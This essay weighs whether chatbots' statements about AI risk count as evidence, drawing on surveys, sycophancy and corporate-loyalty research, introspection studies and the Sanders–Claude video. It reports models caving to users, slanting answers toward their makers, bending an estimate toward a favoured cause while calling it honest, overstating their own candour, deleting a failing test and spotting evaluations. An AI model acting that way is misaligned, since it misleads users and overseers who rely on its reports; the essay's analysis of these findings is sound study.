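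All four chatbots treated human misuse of AI as a more pressing threat than an AI that attacks people. Claude emphasised that AI might help a small group without years of training develop a dangerous pathogen. Grok said that AI could make it easier to design weapons and carry out cyberattacks. ChatGPT added that several crises might happen at once, such as a network failure during a conflict in which false information is spreading.

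The two results conflict less than they seem to. Business Insider's chatbots gave misuse more weight than an attack by hostile machines, which they called the least likely scenario. Kauk's "rogue AI" option is much broader, and its description includes AI that pursues a badly chosen goal too far or only appears to be under control. In Business Insider's test, Gemini ranked this kind of loss of control as the most likely AI catastrophe, and Grok and Claude also discussed it. Claude described a gradual version in which people come to depend on AI in politics, the economy and the military until they can no longer intervene effectively.

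The two questions also differed in scope. Business Insider's was about extinction, while Kauk's also covered permanent disempowerment, which is almost by definition a loss of control. A terrorist with an engineered virus could kill a huge number of people without leaving the survivors permanently powerless. A chatbot could therefore describe misuse as the more immediate danger and loss of control as the more likely route to a permanent catastrophe without contradicting itself. This would also fit the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which, according to Axios, found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control.

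The forced choice probably also made the models look more focused on one cause. Suppose every model gave loss of control a 50% chance of being the main cause, misuse 35%, and the other two causes the remaining 15%. If each model then named the most likely cause, all 241 would choose loss of control. The survey would show complete agreement and miss the 35% chance they all gave misuse, whereas a chatbot answering an open question could mention both causes.

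However, chatbots don't always list misuse first when asked open questions. In *How AI thinks it might end humans* (Cribb, 2026), ChatGPT's list of five dangers began with losing control of a superintelligent AI and put biological threats second. Chicago Sun-Times columnist Neil Steinberg asked Gemini how exactly AI would kill us all. The answer quoted in his column, *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, started with an AI pursuing the wrong goal and then turned to loss of control. Business Insider's instruction to rank scenarios and discuss what experts find credible may have influenced the answers it got as much as the open format did. The difference may also just be chance, since each of these writers reported a single set of answers.

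The survey and the journalists' tests also differ in other ways. Kauk used models without a system prompt or web access, while the chatbots people normally use have a company's instructions and can often search the web. The four well-known chatbots may also not be typical of the 241 models. To isolate the effect of format, researchers could ask the same models about the same outcome on the same day, giving some the list of causes and letting others answer freely. They would then need to sort the free answers into Kauk's four categories without knowing which model wrote each one.

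The answers are fairly consistent on killer robots, at least. In another of the vendor's polls, Opper's *How likely is a Terminator 2 style AI apocalypse?*, five of six models chose "very unlikely" and the sixth chose "moderately unlikely". People who know about AI risk mainly from films may therefore find a chatbot reassuring about killer robots but alarming about a danger they hadn't considered.

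### What developers tell their models to say

Developers influence these answers through training, and some publish the rules they want their models to follow. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec. On 29 October 2026, it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

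Of OpenAI's five core values for its models, honesty and human agency matter most for a question about AI risk. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty means being truthful about what the model knows and where it is uncertain, and that human agency means helping people understand and choose for themselves. These values guide how a model answers but don't specify what probability it should give. A chatbot that followed them would explain why estimates differ so much, and wouldn't try to frighten or calm the person asking.

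The rules also discourage models from avoiding the subject. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced a version from early 2025, endorsed people's freedom to explore and debate ideas, however challenging. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* quotes that version as calling refusal to discuss a topic "itself a form of agenda". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new rules similar to the previous ones in philosophy and practice, so this approach has probably survived. ChatGPT is therefore supposed to discuss whether products like itself could lead to disaster.

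OpenAI's chatbots aren't supposed to campaign about AI risk. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue on their own the company's stated mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. A model that did might take the mission as a reason to warn people about AI or to promote it. The *Model Spec* (2025) also ruled out earning revenue for OpenAI as a goal for the model. Bringing up human extinction while helping someone plan a holiday would be hard to reconcile with these rules, and so would playing down the risk to protect sales.

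Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, and published a new version in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on questions where informed people disagree, and generally not to volunteer its own opinions on divisive political issues. Claude may decline to give an opinion even when asked. Anthropic also asks Claude to be as candid about the company's conduct, products and policy positions as about anything else.

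Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes AI as possibly one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and explains that Anthropic builds it anyway because it thinks safety-focused developers should be among the leaders in the field. Claude therefore learns Anthropic's view of AI risk from the same document that tells it to be even-handed about Anthropic. When Claude says that advanced AI could be very dangerous, a listener can't tell whether the answer comes from the wider debate, from Anthropic's account of it, or from both.

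Published rules also don't reliably predict what a chatbot will say. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe OpenAI's rules as a "north star" that the company keeps adjusting its systems towards. When OpenAI released the October version, it said that its current models did not yet fully follow the rules, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). Kauk queried the models only eight days later, so the new rules can have had little effect on the survey. Two companies' rules also can't easily explain why models from 33 developers gave such similar estimates.

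The rules for answering may have more influence on whether people hear that experts disagree. Kauk's prompt required a number in a fixed format, so a model could express doubt only in its range and a short explanation. In response to open questions, ChatGPT volunteered that there is no consensus that extinction is likely (in Business Insider's test) and that experts disagree about how likely it is (in Cribb's). A student who asks ChatGPT "what are the odds?" may therefore conclude that the answer is about 10%, while a classmate who asks "could AI wipe us out?" learns that experts disagree about the odds.

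## How much evidence is a chatbot's own statement about AI danger?

A statement is evidence for a claim to the extent that the speaker would have said something else if the claim were false. A smoke alarm that sounds all day, for example, is no evidence of smoke, because it would sound without any. So when a chatbot calls advanced AI dangerous, we need to know what it would have answered if advanced AI were safe.

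The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

likelihood ratio = P(statement, if the danger is real) / P(statement, if it is not)

Someone's new odds for the danger should equal their earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that people will lose control of a future AI system, then asks a chatbot, which answers that the danger is serious. Here are two invented chatbots that might have given that answer.

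| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a warning if the danger is real | 80% | 95% |
| Chance of a warning if it is not | 20% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 1.06 |
| Reader's estimate after the warning | 31% | 10.5% |

Chatbot B is more likely to warn of a real danger, but its warning is almost no evidence of one because it would probably have given the same warning if there were no danger.

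Nobody can measure these probabilities for a real chatbot, since that would require a second world in which AI is safe. But researchers can find out what else affects the chatbot's answer. Anything that would produce the same warning whether or not AI is dangerous moves the ratio towards 1.

### Why 241 models are not 241 witnesses

Kauk's survey seems to offer 241 statements instead of one, and agreement between many witnesses is normally strong evidence. That holds only if the witnesses make different mistakes. If *n* sources are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, then their average is as precise as the average of this many independent sources:

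independent opinions = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The correlation, *r*, is 0 if the sources' errors are unrelated and 1 if they all make the same error. For 241 models and an illustrative correlation of 0.9, the formula gives 241 / (1 + 240 × 0.9) = 241/217, or about 1.1 independent opinions. Asking another thousand models would barely change the result, because it cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is 1.11 here.

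We can't calculate how correlated the models' errors are on extinction, because we don't know the right answer. Questions with known answers give a rough idea. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, 241 models would count as 1.3 independent opinions. However, Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so even forecasters with nothing in common would show some correlation.

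Other tasks give similar results. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when 15 small models estimated unfamiliar quantities, their errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.83, or between 0.60 and 0.69 on measures less sensitive to extreme cases. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that classified software together were equivalent to about 1.6 independent models.

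Human experts also read each other's work, and Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.2, the 1,321 AI researchers in the 2023 survey would count as about five independent opinions, still several times more than the models would.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more highly correlated between accurate models than between inaccurate ones. As models improve, they may therefore agree more often even on the questions they get wrong, so closer agreement between newer models doesn't necessarily make their statements better evidence.

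### Repeating what people have written

A chatbot that repeats published estimates still provides some evidence. If advanced AI were clearly safe, researchers would probably have written less alarming things about it, and the chatbot would have learned less alarming answers. This evidence comes from the researchers, however. Someone who has never heard of their survey learns something from a chatbot's estimate of 10%, but someone who has read it should hardly change their mind, because they are mostly hearing from the same people again.

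Models can also pick up people's mistakes. Across five topics, Spiro compared where the three models' forecasts were too high or too low with where human forecasters had gone wrong before ChatGPT existed. The patterns were very similar (a correlation of 0.87), although with so few topics this could be chance. All three models also overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If current models also overestimated the likelihood of extinction, 10% would be too high. But forecasts of elections and product launches are a poor guide to how models forecast an unprecedented event.

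### How training can reward agreement

Sycophancy makes a chatbot's answer depend on who is asking. A common explanation is that companies train chatbots on people's preferences. Raters choose the better of two answers, and the company uses their choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will like. The company then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of Anthropic's preference data, in which matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

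Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically how training can turn a mild preference for agreement into a strong one. In the usual model of rating, the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the two answers' rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Suppose raters choose an answer that agrees with the user over one that disagrees 73% of the time. The formula then gives agreement an extra reward of about 1. If all agreeing answers receive this extra reward, training changes the odds of agreement as follows, where *β* measures how hard the company trains the model to increase its reward:

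odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(*β* × extra reward)

A model that agreed half the time before training will agree 73% of the time if *β* is 1, which matches the raters' preference. If *β* is 2, it will agree 88% of the time, which is more often than the raters wanted.

The effect also depends on how settled the model's answer was before training. With *β* at 1, a model that agreed 2% of the time will agree only about 5% of the time afterward. So this kind of training has little influence on whether a chatbot agrees that Paris is in Spain, but it could have a lot on questions the model might answer either way, probably including AI risk.

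In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) doubt that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, when the models had only learned to predict text and imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score by an average of 4.2 points in four of the nine comparisons, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five.

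These results limit the importance of Shapira and colleagues' mechanism but don't refute it. Their mathematics predicts that sycophancy will increase only where the reward favours agreement, and a model that already agrees 90% of the time has little room to agree more. Two of the models in Yang and colleagues' study were fairly near that level on the opinion test before preference training. But sycophancy fell in some comparisons where it had plenty of room to rise, so raters can't always have been rewarding it. Larger commercial models may also differ, and their developers don't release every stage of training for researchers to test.

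### How often chatbots give way

On Yang and colleagues' opinion test, the finished models chose the user's side 92% to 94% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. On medical and mathematical questions, they abandoned a correct answer 43% to 68% of the time when the user argued against it. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested larger models on questions about images, found that they gave way 58% of the time on average when a user simply stated a wrong answer, 45% when the user cited an authority, and 40% when the user said that other people disagreed.

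People can influence the answer without arguing. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), simulated users made four statements that revealed their political identity in a conversation about abortion. Replies from DeepSeek's and Mistral's chatbots leaned further towards the user's side with each statement, and by the fourth, the link between the user's identity and the reply was about three times as strong as at the start. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) explains that a model can respond to a label alone by inferring what someone with that label believes. A user who mentions working in AI safety might therefore receive a more worried answer than one who mentions investing in AI companies, even if neither gives an opinion. Researchers could test this by adding one sentence about the user to Kauk's prompt.

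That prompt gave no hint of what the questioner believed, so sycophancy can't explain the estimate of 10%. Sycophancy matters more in ordinary conversation. Suppose a chatbot would warn a neutral user 60% of the time if the danger were real and 30% if it weren't, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. If the same chatbot would warn a frightened user 95% of the time if the danger were real and 90% if it weren't, the ratio falls to 1.06, so the frightened user learns less from the warning.

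An answer that goes against the user's obvious wishes is better evidence than one that agrees with them. When a chatbot changes its answer only because the user objects, as Claude may have done over a moratorium, the new answer adds little evidence. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that seven models took more agreeable or noncommittal positions when replying to a user than when assessing the same opinion independently. Users may therefore get better evidence by asking a chatbot to assess an anonymous essay on AI risk without saying what they think of it.

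### Favouring the company that made it

A chatbot may also favour its developer, which has money and a reputation at stake in the debate about AI. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested this by asking 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They used 25 prompts, such as asking what the story implied about the company. Other AI models then rated how favourable each answer was.

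Some models discuss every company more favourably, and some companies have worse scandals, so simply comparing the ratings would be misleading. Finke and Casper therefore calculated a partiality score, which measures how much more favourably a company's models discuss stories about that company than stories about other companies, after accounting for these differences. They also adjusted for the prompt and the model doing the rating.

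Suppose favourability runs from 0 to 1, and a company's models average 0.50 on its own scandals and 0.45 on other companies'. An impartial model averages 0.40 and 0.45 on the same stories. The company's models rate their maker 0.05 more favourably than other companies, while the impartial model rates it 0.05 less favourably, so the partiality score is 0.10. The highest possible score, 1, would mean that the models always rated their own company 1 and the others 0.

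| Company | Partiality score | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

Finke and Casper concluded that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI favour their makers. They found no evidence of this for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. A user couldn't detect a bias of 0.04 from one conversation, but millions of conversations with the same slight bias could affect a company's reputation.

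The experiment can't show why the bias exists. A company might train it in deliberately or create it by accident, for example by training a model on documents that its own employees wrote. A model might also come to protect its maker without anyone training it to. At each of the four companies whose models showed the bias, the newest model was the least biased. That may be real progress, but newer models may also be better at recognising a test. In at least 23 answers, two Claude models wrote that the user might be testing them, for instance to see whether they would accept a fake document that made Anthropic look bad.

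In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested for the same bias without asking about the company's conduct. In one test, a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. The researchers varied only the company's name. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the user named Anthropic, GPT models showed no bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more pessimistic when the user named Google. A question about whether language models will lead to human-level AI produced similar results, even though the company appeared only as a tag on a quoted tweet.

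Gemini's result shows that models don't always favour their makers. Gemini's reasoning sometimes mentioned that AI could reduce Google's advertising revenue, so it may have been assessing Google as an investment rather than the whole industry, as the question asked. The GPT models' neutrality seems to conflict with Finke and Casper's result for OpenAI, but defending a company against a scandal is a different task from forecasting a market. GPT models also weren't neutral in every test. When OpenAI's coding agent graded answers that supposedly came from different models, it favoured OpenAI's older model over Anthropic's on one of two datasets, and Anthropic's agent did the reverse. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude, so their results may make Claude look worse than its rivals.

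A chatbot's bias toward its developer would push its answer to "which AI company is the most careful?" in a clear direction, but the direction is less clear for questions about AI risk in general. Playing down the danger might protect a company's sales, while a warning could benefit a company that presents itself as the cautious developer of a dangerous technology. So someone who knows that Claude slightly favours Anthropic still doesn't know whether to adjust Claude's estimate of existential risk up or down.

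### When a model prefers one answer

The values a model picks up in training can also affect its estimates of things unrelated to its maker. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other, but still asked for the most accurate figure.

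Without bias, half the answers would have favored the good cause. For the most biased models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 90% of answers did, compared with 58% for GPT-5.6. In one example, the good cause would benefit if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 54 million, then kept revising its assumptions until it got 36 million, repeatedly describing its answer as honest.

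This result is worrying for estimates of AI risk, which are also hard to check. A model that learned in training to care about preventing catastrophes might give a higher number because that seems more useful, and its stated reasoning might not reveal this. Nobody has shown that this happens. Researchers could test for it by telling a model that its estimate will influence a vote on safety rules, and varying whether a high or a low figure would help the rules pass.

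### A tilt towards AI in general

Chatbots also tend to overrate AI as a field. For *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus asked 11 models for five suggestions on what to study, what career to choose, where to invest and what business to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. This alone doesn't prove a bias, because AI might be a good suggestion.

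A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The researchers took 495 pairs of similar jobs, one in AI and one not, and asked the models to estimate the salaries. Changing the job title to the AI version while keeping the occupation, location, industry and year the same raised the estimated salary by 10.17% (interval 8.99% to 11.35%). In the real data, the AI jobs paid only 2.66% more than the matching jobs, so the models exaggerated a real difference. All 11 models also overestimated salaries more for AI jobs than for other jobs.

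This bias could make a chatbot underestimate or overestimate the danger. A model that associates AI with success might treat warnings as exaggerated, while one that overstates AI's importance might predict that AI will become extremely powerful, as many forecasts of catastrophe assume. Trabelsi and colleagues measured money and popularity, so their results can't show which happens.

### What models know about themselves

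The evidence so far suggests that a chatbot has no information about AI risk beyond what people have written. But a model might have information about itself that people don't, and its statements would then be a new kind of evidence.

Some experiments suggest that a model's description of itself can be evidence of how it behaves. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a 2025 study led by Betley as evidence that models can sometimes describe a habit they picked up in training, even though nobody told them about it. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models that had learned harmful behaviour through extra training rated themselves as more harmful than the original models did. The original models gave themselves an average misalignment score of 0.04, while one retrained version gave itself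 at least 0.56 on each question. These self-ratings count as evidence because they changed when the models' behaviour changed. A simpler explanation is that a model trained to write like a villain also describes itself like one, but even then the self-rating would have been a useful warning.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, designed a stricter test. They trained the model Llama to predict features of its own answers, such as whether a number it gave would be even. They also trained GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, on the same examples of Llama's behaviour. Llama's predictions were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's, which suggests Llama had information about itself that wasn't in the examples. This worked only for simple tasks. Models failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as a story, and training them to predict their own behaviour didn't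 help them with related tasks.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its internal activity. In some trials, Lindsey then added the pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, such as text in capital letters, and in others added nothing. Each time, Claude had to report whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) adds that false alarms were close to zero.

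These figures can be turned into likelihood ratios. If false alarms happened 1% of the time, a report of something unusual would have a ratio of 20% to 1%, or 20, which is strong evidence. A report of nothing unusual would have a ratio of 80% to 99%, or about 0.8, which is very weak evidence. So if the same held for dangerous tendencies, a model's admission that something was wrong would be much stronger evidence than its assurance that all was well. However, Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable, and the experiment put models in a situation that doesn't occur in normal use.

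Ordinary questions get much worse results. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models, including recent leading ones, to predict their own behaviour in nine tests, such as how often they would lie under pressure or give up a correct answer. The correlation between predictions and behaviour was only 0.04. Showing a model the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. So the models were drawing on general knowledge about AI assistants, not on knowledge of themselves. They also predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

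Binder's result and Blandfort and Pawar's are compatible. Binder and colleagues trained their models on thousands of examples of the models' own behaviour before testing them. Without that training, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. People who ask a chatbot about itself are using a model that hasn't had this training. Even a model that described itself perfectly would describe only its current behaviour, while whether AI will cause human extinction depends on systems that don't exist yet and on what companies and governments do with them.

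### Whether a chatbot can testify

Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot can give testimony, which means telling someone that something is true. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that it can't. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom in holding that to assert something is to take responsibility for it, which includes defending it and acting on it. Brandom's example is a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but has no idea that this is a reason to leave. On this view, machines can't take responsibility for anything, so their outputs give us no reason to believe a claim unless a person takes responsibility for it. A chatbot that puts the risk of extinction at 10% and then helps plan a holiday seems rather like the child, because it doesn't act on its own claim.

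In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) replies that theories of testimony were built around humans, while people now routinely learn things from talking machines. For example, a driver who hears from a navigation system that a road is closed comes to believe it. Freiman proposes a separate category, AI-testimony, for output that makes a claim, is produced and delivered by a machine with no other human directly involved, and seems to the listener like something a person might say.

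Williams and Bayne (2024) take a middle position in *Chatting with Bots*, concluding that chatbots make "proto-assertions", an early form of assertion that they compare with how children learn to assert things. Unlike simpler machines, chatbots can defend their claims, give reasons and withdraw a mistake. But Williams and Bayne also take seriously Butlin and Viebahn's argument that a speaker can make assertions only if losing credibility would be bad for it. A thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough complaints responds to criticism, but losing credibility wouldn't be bad for it.

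A statement can be evidence without being testimony. A thermometer doesn't assert anything, but we still learn the temperature from it. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) makes a similar point about airport announcements, which are equally informative whether a person or a computer makes them. The likelihood ratio of a chatbot's statement therefore doesn't depend on whether the statement counts as testimony.

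Responsibility still matters when nobody can check a claim. We trust a thermometer because people have tested it against known temperatures, and we trust a doctor's forecast partly because the doctor would suffer for being careless. A chatbot's estimate of extinction risk has neither kind of support, because there is no record of past extinctions to test it against and no one at the company has promised that the figure is right. Magnus (2025) argues more generally in *On Trusting Chatbots* that chatbots pose a new problem because the strategies we use to judge familiar sources don't work well on them.

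Petruzella (2025) points out in *The Inconsistency Critique* that people challenge, correct and cite a chatbot's answers on most subjects as if it were testifying, but dismiss whatever it says about its inner states. Petruzella sees no principled reason for this difference. One possible reason is that people can look up what a chatbot says about history but usually can't check a statement such as "I am afraid of what I might become". Experiments like Lindsey's may weaken that reason, since they let researchers check at least some reports about a model's internal activity.

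### Opinions, reports and arguments

How much we need to trust a chatbot depends on the kind of statement it makes. An estimate of existential risk is a general opinion and only as good as its source, so it is weaker evidence if the chatbot copied it or is telling users what they want to hear.

If an AI agent reports that it deleted a failing test instead of fixing the software, an engineer can check the report against the record of what the agent did. A confirmed report is evidence about one kind of AI danger, but most of that evidence comes from the record. Without a record, models' descriptions of their habits are unreliable. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models how they usually present their corrections when they make a mistake. They chose the option of openly admitting the mistake in 96.4% of answers, but did so only 22.9% of the time. Since models tend to describe their behaviour too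 favourably, an admission of bad behaviour is more credible than a denial, unless the user was pressing for a confession.

A chatbot might also argue that a system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Readers can assess this argument without trusting the chatbot, by asking whether future systems will pursue goals in this way and whether engineers could train them to accept being switched off.

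The chatbot still selects which arguments to present. Betley and colleagues had users ask for research on whether having an interesting job matters, because they were considering leaving theirs for a duller one that paid more. Claude models presented the research as more favourable to leaving when the new job was at Anthropic than when the user would be leaving Anthropic. A user could have checked every paper and still been given a slanted picture. Someone who asks a chatbot why AI is dangerous could get a similarly slanted answer, and might learn more by asking for the best opposing arguments in a separate conversation.

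## What happened when chatbots' warnings were used in public debate?

A chatbot's view of AI usually reaches a mass audience because somebody chose the questions and published the answers. Senator Sanders did both in 2026. The Guardian, a British newspaper, had done the same in 2020, though with a message meant to reassure people.

### An essay written to reassure

In September 2020, the Guardian ran an opinion piece under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" The robot was GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. According to the newspaper's note, reproduced in *Will GPT-3’s AI make writers obsolete?*, the Guardian asked for about 500 words on why humans have nothing to fear from AI. It also supplied an opening with a mention of Stephen Hawking's warning about the end of the human race and a promise that AI would not destroy humans. Liam Porr,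 a computer science student at Berkeley, entered the instructions, and GPT-3 produced eight essays.

Editors picked the best parts of the eight essays, cut some lines and rearranged others. They said this took less time than editing many human columns. Mind Matters (2020) objected that the article's most impressive feature, its coherent argument, was the editors' work. According to Futurism, experts thought the piece might mislead the public about what AI could do, since readers learned about the editing only from a note at the end.

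The reassurance didn't convince everyone. Junkee's *‘The Guardian’ Published An Op-Ed By An AI* called the op-ed one of the least convincing columns its staff had read in a while and said, at least half-jokingly, that they were terrified. In one passage, GPT-3 wrote that it would sit in the background while humans went on hating and fighting each other. The Guardian's *A human wrote this article. You shouldn’t be scared of GPT-3*, a reply from the same week, discussed the op-ed mainly as a threat to writers' jobs and described that threat as largely illusory for now.

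Readers may have distrusted the promise because a machine made it, because the text was sinister, or because the headline included a question about whether they were scared. Nobody showed other readers the same essay under a human name, so we can't tell how much the AI byline contributed to the distrust.

### What Claude told Sanders

Sanders posted *I spoke to AI agent Claude* (2026), a nine-minute conversation with Claude, on YouTube on 19 March 2026. He sits at a long table in a dark room and questions a phone on a microphone stand while slightly sinister music plays. Claude answers in a young woman's voice. The video's description calls what the AI says about the dangers of AI "shocking" and says it "should wake us up". The video had about 2.6 million views by 24 March, according to *Bernie Sanders Had a Long Conversation With AI. Reddit Didn’t Hold Back* (Aiello, 2026).

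The conversation was about privacy and political manipulation, not existential risk. Sanders asked how much information AI collects and what would surprise Americans about it. Claude replied that companies collect people's browsing history, location, purchases and even how long they pause on a web page, and feed this data into AI systems that build detailed profiles. When Sanders asked why, Claude said, "Money, Senator, it's fundamentally about profit."

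Claude also said that companies use the profiles to charge people different prices for the same product, and that political campaigns use them too. IBTimes UK quotes Claude's example of one voter seeing a message about protecting jobs while another sees one that stokes fear about immigration. Claude said campaigns could pick out voters by their vulnerabilities, such as money worries or social isolation.

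Sanders then asked Claude about a moratorium, or temporary halt, on new data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. He had already proposed one. In his written case for it, he mentions the power of the companies building AI and experts who fear that AI could escape human control. Claude said a moratorium would buy time for safeguards, but that a more targeted approach might be better. It suggested requiring explicit consent, limiting what data companies can use for training, and letting people see and delete their information.

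Sanders objected that AI companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to prevent those safeguards. He said Claude might be right that they were the better approach, but they weren't going to happen, and he asked whether a moratorium made sense given that. "You're absolutely right, Senator," Claude answered. It said it had been naive about the political reality and called a moratorium a pragmatic response.

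Sanders had given Claude a reason for this reversal and had also changed the question, though many critics treated the reversal as plain sycophancy. Claude first compared a moratorium with targeted rules. The follow-up assumed that Congress wouldn't pass those rules, and someone could consistently prefer the rules but settle for a moratorium without them. Sanders's point about lobbying also had some basis. IBTimes UK notes that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced $100 million in August 2025 for a political committee opposed to strict AI regulation.

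However, Claude overlooked the obvious objection that if lobbyists can block privacy rules, they can presumably block a moratorium on their own data centres too. An independent adviser would probably have raised this before agreeing, so Claude's quick and complete reversal does look more like deference than a considered change of mind.

Researchers could test this by repeating the conversation many times with different objections. In some runs the senator would make Sanders's point about lobbying, and in others he would argue that even targeted rules would only help China. If Claude conceded to both equally quickly, its agreement would be very weak evidence about data centres.

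### When the questioner claims to be Donald Trump

The day after Sanders posted the video, Will Manidis, the founder of a language model company, posted a comparison on X. Manidis wrote that Claude had admitted to Sanders that it collected data on a huge scale, but had told a user who claimed to be President Trump that the collection was mostly harmless. In the second answer, Claude said the real problem was Clearview, a facial recognition company. Gizmodo reported the comparison and concluded that Claude had probably tailored its answers to what each politician cares about.

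The comparison seems to rest on a single conversation with each supposed politician, and chatbots' answers vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose Claude gives an alarming answer 60% of the time and a reassuring one 40% of the time, no matter who is asking. One try for each name would produce an alarming answer for Sanders and a reassuring one for Trump 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4). If ten people tried it, there would be a 94% chance that at least one got this result, and people are more likely to post a striking contrast than two similar answers.

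Manidis may well still be right, since larger experiments have found chatbots leaning towards a user's apparent politics. To find out whether this happened here, someone would have to ask an identically worded question dozens of times under each name and dozens of times with no name. They would also have to check the answers for accuracy, because two answers can stress different companies without either being false.

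### A mirror, or a company's product on the record

Mike Masnick argued in Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets* that an interview with a chatbot shows only how the chatbot was prompted, since one that is asked scary questions will give scary answers.

Masnick also thought Claude's answers conflated several kinds of company. Data brokers and advertising firms do most of the tracking of people's browsing, location and purchases, while Anthropic makes its money from subscriptions and selling access to its models. A viewer who heard an AI describe what "companies" do could easily take it as a confession about Anthropic, as Manidis seems to have done. In Masnick's view, these businesses need different laws, and politicians who confuse them will write rules that don't work for any of them.

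To illustrate the main point, Masnick interviewed Claude about the video, after telling it about the article and saying the interview was meant to show how silly the exercise was. Claude agreed that the questions had almost certainly shaped the alarming answers and called the moratorium exchange the most revealing part of the video. Masnick told readers about the priming and warned them not to trust this interview any more than the senator's.

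The counter-interview shows that an openly primed Claude will criticise the video, but it can't show how much Sanders's wording affected the original answers, because Masnick changed both the instructions and the questions. Masnick also wrongly said in one question that Sanders had told Claude it was being naive, when Claude had used that word about itself. Claude didn't correct the mistake, which gives some support to Masnick's case.

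The mirror comparison goes too far, though, because Claude at first disagreed with Sanders about the moratorium. But as Masnick points out, nobody outside the senator's team knows whether they gave Claude instructions before filming.

Gizmodo was kinder to Sanders. It found nothing groundbreaking in Claude's answers but thought they confirmed what many people already know about how companies collect and sell their data. Viewers can check much of this without relying on Claude. Aiello points to reporting on the grocery service Instacart's pricing experiments and to the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, which involved the data of about 87 million Facebook users.

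Gizmodo also suggested that if Congress ever questions Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about how the company operates, members could read out Claude's answers. Amodei would then have to say either that Claude gives out bad information or that its answers revealed more than his own have. This is a reasonable way to use a chatbot's statement, because the evidence would come from Amodei's reply. But if Masnick is right that Claude was mostly describing data brokers and advertisers, Amodei could say that instead.

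### How people took the video

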